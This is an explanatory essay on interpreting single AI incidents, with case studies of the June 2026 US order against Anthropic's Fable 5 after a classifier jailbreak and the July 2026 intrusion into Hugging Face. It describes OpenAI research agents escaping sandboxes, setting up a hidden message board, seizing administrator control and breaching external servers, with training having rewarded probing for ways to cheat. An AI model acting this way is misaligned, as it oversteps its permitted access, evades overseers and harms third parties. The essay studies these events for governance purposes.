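# How regulators and AI companies should act on ambiguous evidence from a single AI incident

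## Why a single AI incident is hard to interpret

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or comes close to causing it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) found that most policy bodies, including the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), count only events that led to actual harm, while others, such as the public AI Incident Database, also count near misses. Regulators and AI companies often have to respond to an incident before anyone knows what caused it or what it implies about AI systems in general. They had to do so twice in the summer of 2026, first before the US government's June order against two models from the AI company Anthropic, and again in July after models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

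A single AI incident is hard to interpret partly because one observation can't show a trend. The larger problem is that the same report usually fits several explanations, and a response that makes sense under one can be useless or harmful under another.

### What an incident report can mean

In an invented example, a company reports that one of its models found an unknown flaw in widely used software and, without human help, used it to break into a computer. At least five hypotheses could explain the report.

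| Hypothesis | What it would mean in the example | Response it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Capability jump: a real and sudden gain in what AI systems can do, beyond what existing systems or the earlier trend would give | Earlier models fail at the same task, even with the same tools and the same number of attempts | Restrict the model, warn software makers, and expect rival models to catch up |
| Old ability, newly noticed | Models already on the market can do it too, but nobody had tried | Test more widely and repair software faster; restricting only the new model achieves little |
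| Failed safeguard | The ability was no surprise, but a filter or a sandbox (an isolated test environment) did not stop the break-in | Repair the safeguard and look for the same weakness elsewhere |
| Unusual test conditions | Testers had switched off the model's refusals, or given it source code and thousands of attempts | Repeat the test under ordinary conditions before drawing conclusions about ordinary use |
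| Publicity | People did the hard steps, or the flaw was trivial, and the announcement left that out | Ask for the records before changing any rule |

More than one explanation can be true. The new model may be better at finding flaws than its predecessors, and the company may also have tested it in a badly built sandbox. Platformer's July 2026 column *A big week for AI denialism* made this point about the Hugging Face intrusion, arguing that a company can be responsible for what its models do even though it does not fully control them. A regulator who accepts that will probably want two responses, one aimed at the company's practices and one at the model.

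A report that a model misbehaved also does not necessarily show that it has a new ability. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a series from the Washington think tank CSIS, separates what a model can do from whether it behaves as its developers and users intended. A model may disobey but be too weak to do much damage, while an obedient model may be dangerous if a criminal uses it.

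Outsiders could sort the hypotheses quickly if they had certain facts. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, list several questions that the researcher Stephen Casper raised after the July intrusion. One was how hard the sandbox was to escape, since an easy escape points towards a failed safeguard and a hard one towards ability. He also asked what prompts and incentives the testers gave the models, whether the models lacked the safeguards of the versions on public sale, and how much time and effort it took to stop them. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of public reports about AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), similarly recommends separating four things: the harm that occurred, the capability shown, the AI's role in causing the event, and the kind of disclosure the report came from. The severity of the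 harm does not show how capable the AI was, because even a modest ability can cause great harm and an impressive one may cause none.

Earlier test results help only partly in deciding whether an ability is new, because tests can miss abilities or overstate them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second edition of the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by more than 100 experts, warn that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability can escape notice before release. Even a model that passed its tests may therefore have already had the ability seen in the incident. In the other direction, *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* points to inflated test scores and to test settings that differ materially from the real world.

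The people who describe an incident may also have a stake in how it is interpreted. Commentators read the July intrusion variously as a warning, as reassurance and as marketing, and Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* argued that the attacked company had as much reason to spin the story as OpenAI did. An account from an interested party can still be accurate, but readers should ask which details that party would have had reason to leave out.

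### Overreaction and underreaction

A regulator or company overreacts when its response is stronger than the evidence and the stakes justified at the time of the decision, and underreacts when its response is weaker than they justified. Strength here covers more than severity. *Incomplete assessments*, a study of Covid-19 policy, judges whether a response is proportionate by its intensity, timing and scope, relative to the size of the problem, the available evidence and the wider consequences. A regulator that suspends every model a company sells because one has a fault has the scope wrong. A company that makes an excellent repair two months late may still have underreacted.

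Either error can be deliberate. In *Deliberate disproportionate policy response*, Maor (2019) observes that policy scholars tend to treat both as unintended, and argues that they should also allow for deliberate ones. For instance, an official might choose a harsh measure, knowing that the evidence does not support it, because the public wants action.

Each error also makes the other more likely over time. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, notes that false alarms erode credibility and create pressure to relax standards, while missed alarms let harm build up undetected. An overreaction this year can therefore make an underreaction more likely next year, a risk that people seldom consider when they argue over a single incident.

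Whether a restriction was an overreaction depends on what was known when the decision was made. Suppose an official restricts a model because there is a 20% chance that it is seriously dangerous, and that estimate is exactly right. In about four out of five such cases, the model will turn out not to be seriously dangerous. That alone doesn't make those restrictions overreactions, just as a year without a fire doesn't make it a mistake to have bought fire insurance.

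People tend to judge a decision partly by how it turned out, even when they know the risks it carried. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate the thinking behind a set of medical decisions, on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add about five years to his life expectancy, but that killed 8% of patients. The students knew the risk in both versions of the case, but they gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across 140 matched pairs of ratings, the successful version scored higher in 44% and the failed version in 9%, with ties in the rest. Twenty students is a small sample, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a replication with 692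 online participants and a plan registered in advance, found the bias again.

Baron and Hershey accept that when someone judging a decision cannot find out what the decision maker knew, a bad result is a clue that the decision maker had reason to expect one. This applies to AI companies, which usually know far more about their own models than any outsider does. When a company ignores a warning and harm follows, the harm is some evidence of what the company knew, though its internal records would be much better evidence.

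### Delay, haste and reversibility

Bengio and colleagues call the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain abilities quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Policymakers may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, or leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. The first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), named sudden leaps in capability as a case in which waiting could make it impossible to reduce the harm. Delay is therefore most harmful when an incident reflects such a leap, which is also the hardest explanation to confirm from a single incident.

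Researchers disagree about how much evidence to require before acting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from the AI company Google DeepMind, accepts that waiting for conclusive evidence is not an option where the possible harm is severe. But it adds that precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to backfire, and it puts off addressing some risks until more is known about the capabilities behind them. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) worry more about delay. They argue that too high a standard of proof leads to the systematic neglect of certain risks, and note that calls for more evidence helped delay action on tobacco in the 1960s and on fossil fuels in the 1980s. Those precedents show that an industry can abuse a demand for evidence, though not that any particular demand is an abuse. Casper and colleagues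 also draw a practical proposal from them that is hard to dispute, which is that a government that wants to base decisions on evidence should first make sure somebody is producing it.

Economists reach a similar conclusion. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, treats a decision as irreversible if it commits resources or creates costs that nobody can recover later. When such a decision has uncertain benefits, waiting to learn more can be worthwhile. The chapter's example is a forest that its owner can preserve or turn into farmland. Clearing the forest now rules out preserving it later, but an owner who waits can still do either. If the forest proves valuable, preserving it yields 320 units of benefit and clearing it late yields 140. If it proves ordinary, preserving it yields 60 and clearing it late still yields 140. An owner who waits can choose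 the better option in each case, but waiting has value only if the owner will learn which kind of forest it is.

The value of information is the expected benefit of learning something before choosing, and in an AI incident it can be large. A week of testing might show that older models have the same ability, which would change the response completely. But both acting and waiting can have irreversible effects. The OECD chapter gives the example of global warming, where money spent on prevention can't be recovered, but damage to the climate may be permanent too. Similarly, a company can't recall copies of a model it has released for public download, and customers who leave during a suspension may not return.

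This is why it matters so much whether a measure is reversible. A fixed two-week suspension with a list of tests to run has drawbacks, but it leaves most later choices open and provides time to learn more. A permanent ban needs much stronger evidence, and so does a decision to release the model anyway. A restriction described as temporary can easily outlast the reason for it if it has no end date and no test attached.

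### Probability and deep uncertainty

Three terms from probability help describe how far one incident should change someone's mind. The prior probability of a hypothesis is how likely someone judged it to be before seeing a piece of evidence, and the posterior probability is how likely they judge it afterwards. The two are connected by the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is false.

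Suppose a regulator thinks that 5% of reports like the one in the example reflect a capability jump, and that this report's details are four times as likely if there was a jump as if there wasn't. The prior odds of a jump are 5 to 95. Multiplying by 4 gives odds of 20 to 95, so the probability of a jump is 20 out of 115, or about 17%.

A jump is now more than three times as likely as before, but it probably still didn't happen. People who focus on only one of these facts will disagree with those who focus on the other. Whether 17% is high enough to act on depends on how burdensome the measure would be and how much harm a jump would do if nobody responded to it.

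The number 4 also obscures differences among the other explanations, because "no capability jump" groups them all together. A piece of evidence can rule out one of them without ruling out the others. For example, the victim's own computer logs might show that the break-in was not a publicity stunt but do little to show whether it resulted from a capability jump or a broken sandbox.

Counting published incidents is a poor way to estimate the 5%. Among the 336 main records in *The Agent Incident Registry*, the kind of disclosure accounts for much of the apparent pattern in outcomes and in how independently the agents acted. *The Agent Incident Registry* warns against treating such reports as failure rates in actual use. It also declares a conflict of interest, because its compilers' employer sells security products for AI agents, but this warning is unlikely to help sales. Two careful people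 could therefore start from quite different priors without either being able to prove the other wrong.

Interpreting a single AI incident can involve deep uncertainty. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American policy research organisation RAND, applies the term where experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, what the probabilities are, or how to value the possible outcomes. All three problems can arise at once. Experts may disagree about how an ability in a laboratory leads to harm outside it, how likely that is, and how many lost benefits a given reduction in risk is worth. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that in such conditions, advice built on predictions can undermine trust and hinder good decisions.

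### Four methods

Four methods deal with this ambiguity in different ways. Bayesian updating estimates how likely something is by revising its probability by the likelihood ratio of each new piece of evidence, so it needs a prior to start from. Info-gap analysis measures how wrong the best estimate can be before an option fails a stated requirement, such as a ceiling on losses. Options that tolerate larger errors rank higher. Minimax regret selects the option whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is how much worse an option does in a given future than the best option for that future. It uses no probabilities, and British energy planners call it least worst regret. In robust decision making (RDM), analysts test options against many simulated futures, find the conditions under which each one fails, and revise the options accordingly.

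## The June 2026 US order against two Anthropic models

All four methods need an account of what the evidence shows. In June 2026, the US government forced two Anthropic models off the market while officials and Anthropic still disagreed about what the evidence showed.

### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. According to the launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), they were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, to a small group of vetted defenders in a programme called Project Glasswing. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. When a classifier blocked a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, which happened in fewer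 than 5% of sessions.

Within days, researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Amazon told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials on June 11, during a call about something else, and that they sent him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak, but added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading company's models.

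At 1 p.m. the next day, officials told Anthropic on a call that it had 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. Anthropic did not do so, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, imposing export controls. Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model, even inside the United States. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick that night about the effect of the letter, Lutnick replied that taking the models offline was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

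### What officials had in hand

Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter contained no details of the danger and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. Officials had more information than that, though much of it did not concern Amazon's finding.

Some of the evidence was public. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had tested Fable 5's safeguards, and its red-team lead, Xander Davies, posted the results on launch day. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) quotes his post. The testers built a jailbreak in only a few hours that got malicious answers to single questions. After two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task. Davies called this substantial progress towards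 a universal jailbreak, which would let a user work with the model as if it had no safeguards.

On June 11 Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, also described a classified finding. He said that the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), General Joshua Rudd, had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. Security Affairs' *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours* takes the remark from The Economist. TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software*, which draws on the Associated Press, adds that this was a controlled exercise with Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic had given to selected firms in April. The remark reached the public second-hand, without any account of how much access or help the model started with. If it is even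 roughly right, it is strong evidence that models of this class can do serious damage. The exercise did not involve Fable 5, so the remark is not evidence about that model's safeguards.

Foreign access worried officials too. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had given Mythos to a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China, and a source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off the firm's access when the government asked. Semafor reported, citing unnamed sources, that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used Amazon's jailbreak. But Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, notes that the basis for this suspicion was unclear, and Anthropic said the White House never raised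 the matter with the company.

Officials gave different reasons for the order. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak, that the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). He added that no other department had reviewed the order, since a letter of this kind does not require such a review.

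Kessler said that assessing models was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department. An unnamed official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it was clear that the issue needed attention. Neither described the results, so it is hard to tell whether officials took the most useful step open to them, comparing Fable 5 with other models, before they acted.

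### The comparison with weaker models

On June 12, Anthropic was already arguing that public models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do what Amazon had seen, and it tested this more widely over the next two weeks. It reported that many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, and that every model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration. It named eight models, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

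This result pushes the likelihood ratio for a new capability towards 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official thinks there is a 20% chance that Fable 5 has given the public a new hacking ability. Before seeing any comparison, the official might expect a demonstration like Amazon's 90% of the time if that is true and 10% of the time if it is false. The ratio is 9, which raises the probability from 20% to about 69%. Then the official learns that every weaker model can do the same thing. The 10% should have been about 90%, because the demonstration would very likely have appeared even without a new ability. The ratio drops to 1, and the probability goes back to 20%.

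The test is informative only to the extent that it matched the original conditions. Anthropic did not state in its post how many attempts each model needed or how much guidance it received, and a tester who already knows where a flaw is can steer a weak model to it. Amazon's set-up had a similar limitation, which Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, described in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws themselves, so they discovered no new flaws. They also gave the code to a Claude Opus model, so a comparison with a weaker model was possible from the beginning.

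Nearly 150 other security specialists agreed with Anthropic and signed an open letter against the order, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that they wrote that models such as GPT-5.5 and Kimi could reproduce the reported findings. But Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read the report when they signed. Their letter is good evidence of current models' general capabilities but weaker evidence about this particular finding.

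With a likelihood ratio of one, Amazon's demonstration left the probability of danger unchanged, so it also wasn't evidence that the model is safe. There were already strong reasons to think the danger from the underlying model was real. Anthropic itself maintains that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model.

### Whether the safeguard failed

The comparison can't show whether Fable 5's safeguards failed, because it covers only what the model produced, not what else the same technique might have made it produce. A museum should find out how a stranger got past its guards even if he left with only a free leaflet that he could have picked up outside.

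An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not a comparable threat because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. This is probably the best argument for the government's position. If the official is right, a gap in Fable 5's safeguards is more serious than the same gap in a weaker model, even when the two models produce identical output, because it could expose greater capabilities.

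Anthropic replied that the gap did not expose anything dangerous. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a user who gets slightly past them is still far from anything harmful. Anthropic called these extra blocked requests a safety margin, and said that Amazon's technique had got past the classifiers only within that margin. Moussouris went further and denied that there had been a bypass at all, since the researchers had asked for ordinary defensive work.

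A direct way to decide between these views is to try the same technique on tasks that only a Mythos-class model can do. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability, but the company was judging its own product. It also reports that CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The official who spoke to Axios said that CAISI and the NSA had found Anthropic's first round of changes inadequate. Both statements may be accurate, since strong safeguards can fall short of a very high standard, but each comes from one side of the dispute, and the official is anonymous.

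The UK institute's results are more troubling for Anthropic than Amazon's. Its testers obtained openly malicious output, made rapid progress and had no obvious stake in the dispute. Their results are also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's June 12 statement that every jailbreak disclosed to it had produced either benign responses or minor findings, unless weaker models would have given the same malicious answers. However, Anthropic had offered outsiders rewards for finding a universal jailbreak, and more than 1,000 hours of testing had produced none. Together, these results suggest that the safeguards were better than those on earlier models, but that a skilled team could still get through some of them in days.

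### Was the order an overreaction?

Moussouris called the order heavy-handed, hasty and misguided, and told Axios that it seemed far out of line with the contents of Amazon's report. She had seen the report because Anthropic wanted her opinion, and her company sells help with handling software vulnerabilities. She also sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. Administration officials regarded her as a "radical Democrat", which does not address her technical points.

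Everyone else involved also had something at stake. Anthropic had filed for a stock market listing after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion, and it needed investors to believe that it could keep its best models on sale. The administration had been fighting the company for months. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that President Trump told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's products, after the company sought to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply chain risk. Sacks denied any connection between this dispute and the June order. Senator Warner had passed on the NSA chief's alarming remark, but he also told CyberScoop that the administration's hostility raised serious questions about its motives.

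Amazon's warning is more credible because Amazon, as a large investor in Anthropic, stood to lose from a shutdown. Some critics told Anthropic that it had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. A government can reasonably believe a company that says its own model is dangerous, although Anthropic had made that claim about Mythos without its safeguards.

Given what officials knew on June 12, a short suspension of Fable 5 was easy to defend. Anthropic itself considered the model dangerous without safeguards but would not pause sales, and a British report described rapid progress against those safeguards. Lutnick's order went well beyond that. It also covered Mythos 5, which vetted partners were already using without the cybersecurity safeguards, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards was no reason to withdraw Mythos 5. The worry about Chinese access could have justified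 limits on some foreign users, but the order also applied to British hospitals and Anthropic's own engineers. In CyberScoop's *Anthropic disables new models after government calls them a national security concern*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations accepted that targeted controls on access to models could be legitimate but called the blanket restriction highly questionable.

The government also published no test for ending the order. On June 18, members of Congress were still asking the Commerce Department what criteria it would use to restore access, on what timetable, and who would decide (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). On the public evidence, the order's scope and open-endedness were an overreaction, but the decision to intervene was not. That judgment would change if the government had classified evidence that hostile actors already had the jailbreak.

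### The return of the models and the costs

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington within two days of the order. On June 26 Lutnick allowed the company to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations without a licence. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter, which cites "significant progress" in the talks and his finding that appropriate safeguards were in place. The list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1.

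Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. With the classifier, Fable 5 now flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging and passes them to Opus 4.8, though Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. She seems to have been wrong that it couldn't be fixed, but at least partly right about the effect on defenders.

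The order itself did more harm. According to Anthropic, it recalled a product available to hundreds of millions of people. Security teams lost a tool for finding and fixing flaws, while attackers could still use the other models that Anthropic had tested. Tom Tugendhat, a British MP, complained that dozens of hospitals and companies in Britain had lost access overnight. Politicians in France and Britain took the shutdown as proof that their countries should not depend on American AI. That loss of trust may last much longer than the 19 days Fable 5 was unavailable.

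The order may also reduce the information officials get from AI companies, which they will depend on to interpret the next incident. Nolan reports that Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage companies from being open with the government.

### A proposed severity scale

Anthropic blamed part of the confusion on the lack of an agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. It began drafting a four-criterion scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

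| Criterion | Question | What earns a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Weaker models or common tools can do the same |
| Breadth | On how many different targets or kinds of attack does it work? | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and skill does it take to turn it into an attack? | It needs expert prompting and many attempts |
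| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret |

In the early draft that Anthropic published after the models returned, reviewers add up the four scores to reach a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the one below. They start every assessment by comparing the jailbroken model's capabilities with those of weaker models. If the capability gain is zero, they stop scoring and rate the jailbreak level 0. Based on Anthropic's own test results, Amazon's finding would probably be rated level 0.

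Capability gain depends on the date. The draft's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw from December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell before anyone else could would have been severe then. Today it would score zero, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

That is sensible for a single known flaw, but it causes a problem for general abilities. As dangerous models spread, a jailbreak that exposes the same dangerous ability will score lower and lower, even though an attacker could still do as much damage with it. The score also depends heavily on who chooses the models for comparison, and a company under investigation has an obvious reason to pick ones that lower it.

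The scale may also miss a weakness that is still developing, because it grades what a jailbreak has already achieved. The UK testers went from single answers to multi-step tasks in two days, so a score from the first evening would soon have been out of date. Anthropic's draft does let reviewers raise a score, but never lower it, when they think the criteria understate the risk.

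## OpenAI's early warnings and the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

The order against Anthropic came one day after Amazon's warning reached the White House. OpenAI, by contrast, saw signs for almost two months that AI agents were getting out of their test environments before it understood them. Staff noticed such signs in late May, late June and early July, but each time the work continued or soon resumed, and the agents then broke into Hugging Face.

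Most of what outsiders know about those weeks comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* and a longer technical report, both released on August 26, 2026. OpenAI had reason to play down its mistakes, so the missed warnings it admits to are probably real. But its list of missed warnings may be incomplete, because the outside review published alongside was not meant to confirm the company's account.

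### The first sightings

In May, OpenAI was training several research models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. Many of the agents ran in sandboxes with no internet access and no permitted way to contact each other. On May 12, an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note asking for it on a shared internal service. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the service became an unplanned message board. By May 26, some agents had reached the internet, partly using information from the board. Around that time, an internal team noticed an agent using the board and some cases of forbidden internet access.

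The board was weak evidence of a new ability. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents set it up with credentials the company had given them, so they did not need to hack anything. It was much stronger evidence that the sandboxes did not isolate the agents as intended. Nobody could have predicted the Hugging Face intrusion from it, and halting all training would have been excessive. A proportionate response would have been to tell the security staff, search for similar cases and check whether training was rewarding the behaviour.

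That last check might have mattered most, because the research model that later led the intrusion was trained during this period. OpenAI found afterwards that in one of the training runs that helped produce it, agents had increasingly probed their surroundings for ways to cheat, and that training had reinforced this behavior.

### The June alert and the July restart

On June 26, agents taking a test called ExploitGym gained administrator control of the shared service. In ExploitGym, a model must exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden string of text, known as a flag. OpenAI had switched off some of the models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted staff that something was scanning the research network. Responders traced the scan to the test and found that agents were using the service both as a message board and as a route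 into the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.

A hacking test is bound to produce activity that looks like hacking, so the scan alone was weak evidence of anything unusual. But a working sandbox should have prevented both the message board and the movement into the network, so finding them came close to proving that the isolation had failed. The staff still could not tell whether the models had a new ability, but stopping the test made sense either way.

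Stopping would also have been cheap and easy to reverse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a week's pause costs $200,000 and would prevent an escape into another company's systems that would cost $20 million. Pausing is then worthwhile if the chance of an escape that week without a pause is above 1%. Staff had just found agents moving through the network, so they could hardly have put the chance lower than that. By this reasoning, which doesn't depend on anything that happened after June 27, the decision was an underreaction.

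The people on call may deserve little of the blame. If they handled hundreds of alerts a week, they would have learned to expect harmless explanations. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern and who can stop a run, which suggests that the earlier rules left too much to the judgement of those on call.

On July 4, heavy use by the agents took the shared service down. The next day, responders found an unauthorised administrator account and other signs that agents had taken over the service. This time OpenAI reacted strongly. It took the service offline that day, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weaknesses it knew about and, on July 6, reported the flaw to the software's maker. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7. By the next day, agents had built a new message board and reached the internet again by another route.

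The response quickly and competently repaired the software flaw that had let the agents out, but it did not address why so many of them kept trying. The leaders of the July 5 response did not grasp the significance of the message board, although one team had seen it in May and responders had identified it on June 27. OpenAI had the evidence it needed, but the people handling the incident did not have all of it.

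OpenAI also restarted the tests without monitoring software that reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, and flags signs of misconduct. The company was already running this software on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents. It estimates that the monitors it was using in August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, since OpenAI made it after learning what to look for. Even so, on July 7 it would have been reasonable to restart with a few closely monitored agents instead of the tens of thousands launched in the tests that began on July 8.

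### Two investigations of the same attack

On July 10, an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online. Over the next three days, agents used the credentials and previously unknown software flaws to run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and download four private code repositories.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributes the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents and describes a log of more than 17,000 events. It doesn't identify the model behind the agents, but raises the possibility of a jailbroken commercial model or a freely downloadable one without restrictions. The attack actually came mainly from an unreleased research model taking a test at an AI company, an explanation few people would have considered.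 Anyone who assigns probabilities to explanations should reserve some for one that nobody has thought of.

Commercial models also refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack, because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company used a downloadable Chinese model instead. Tightening safeguards after an incident can therefore hinder the people who respond to the next one.

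OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. It had some reason to suspect its own agents. Hugging Face had written that the attacking system seemed to be built on a tool for security research, and OpenAI was running thousands of agents on security tasks, some of which had already escaped twice. But many other groups run such tools, and OpenAI believed it had closed the gap. A fair estimate of the probability that its agents were responsible might have been low, but searching its own records for traffic to Hugging Face would have taken very little effort. The delay was harmful because agents were still attacking OpenAI's internal systems at the time.

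On July 19, a security tool flagged unusual use of credentials inside OpenAI. The company began stopping the ExploitGym runs, although nothing yet connected the alert to Hugging Face. On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI blocked the test completely, cut back network access and announced its involvement the next day. By July 25 it had stopped all training and use of the research model. OpenAI handled the ambiguous evidence well by taking a limited measure at once and stronger ones as it learned more, but the June 27 evidence had already justified the limited measure.

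OpenAI (2026) called the event unprecedented in its July 21 announcement. The announcement identified two models, both with reduced safeguards: GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on public sale, and "an even more capable pre-release model". It did not mention the sightings in May or the alert in June. A week later, the company clarified that the second model was a research prototype it had never meant to release. Until then, readers could reasonably have thought that a model about to go on sale had led the attack.

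### What people made of it in July

Outsiders had little information. The software developer Simon Willison counted three documents: a May paper describing ExploitGym and the two companies' announcements. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions on July 23 because the investigation was still under way. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date.

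*The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) identified three competing accounts of the intrusion. Enthusiasts saw proof of how capable AI had become. Hugging Face's own chief executive, Clément Delangue, found it "quite mind-blowing" that the attack had happened autonomously. People worried about humanity losing control of AI felt vindicated, and Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI renewed his call for an international ban on developing superintelligent AI. Many security specialists thought OpenAI had simply done a bad job of containing a dangerous test. Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits called it "a containment failure with the safeties turned off".

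Kate Klonick, a law professor, favoured the last account and criticised OpenAI, which she said had described its own failure as a demonstration of its models' power shortly before an expected stock market listing. She borrowed the historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype", for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims and so helps to advertise them. She did not accuse OpenAI of staging the breach. She worried that lawmakers who believed the flattering version would write rules for unstoppable machines, when the problem was a careless company, and that such rules would be hard to replace later. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins more bluntly called the announcement publicity first and an admission of fault second.

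The story cannot be only OpenAI's marketing, though, because five days before OpenAI announced its involvement, Hugging Face had described an attack run from start to finish by autonomous agents. Platformer noted that this was the first publicly known case of an autonomous system designing and carrying out such an attack, and that some safety experts thought OpenAI's models had now reached a "critical" level of hacking ability.

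These accounts conflict less than they seemed to. Delangue was talking about what the models could do, Miotti about what they might do against people's wishes, and Guido about how OpenAI had run the test. In late July, Guido's point had the strongest evidence, because OpenAI had admitted that the models got out and that it had reduced their safeguards. There was little evidence about why the agents had acted as they did, and much of it turned out to be wrong.

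### What the August reports changed

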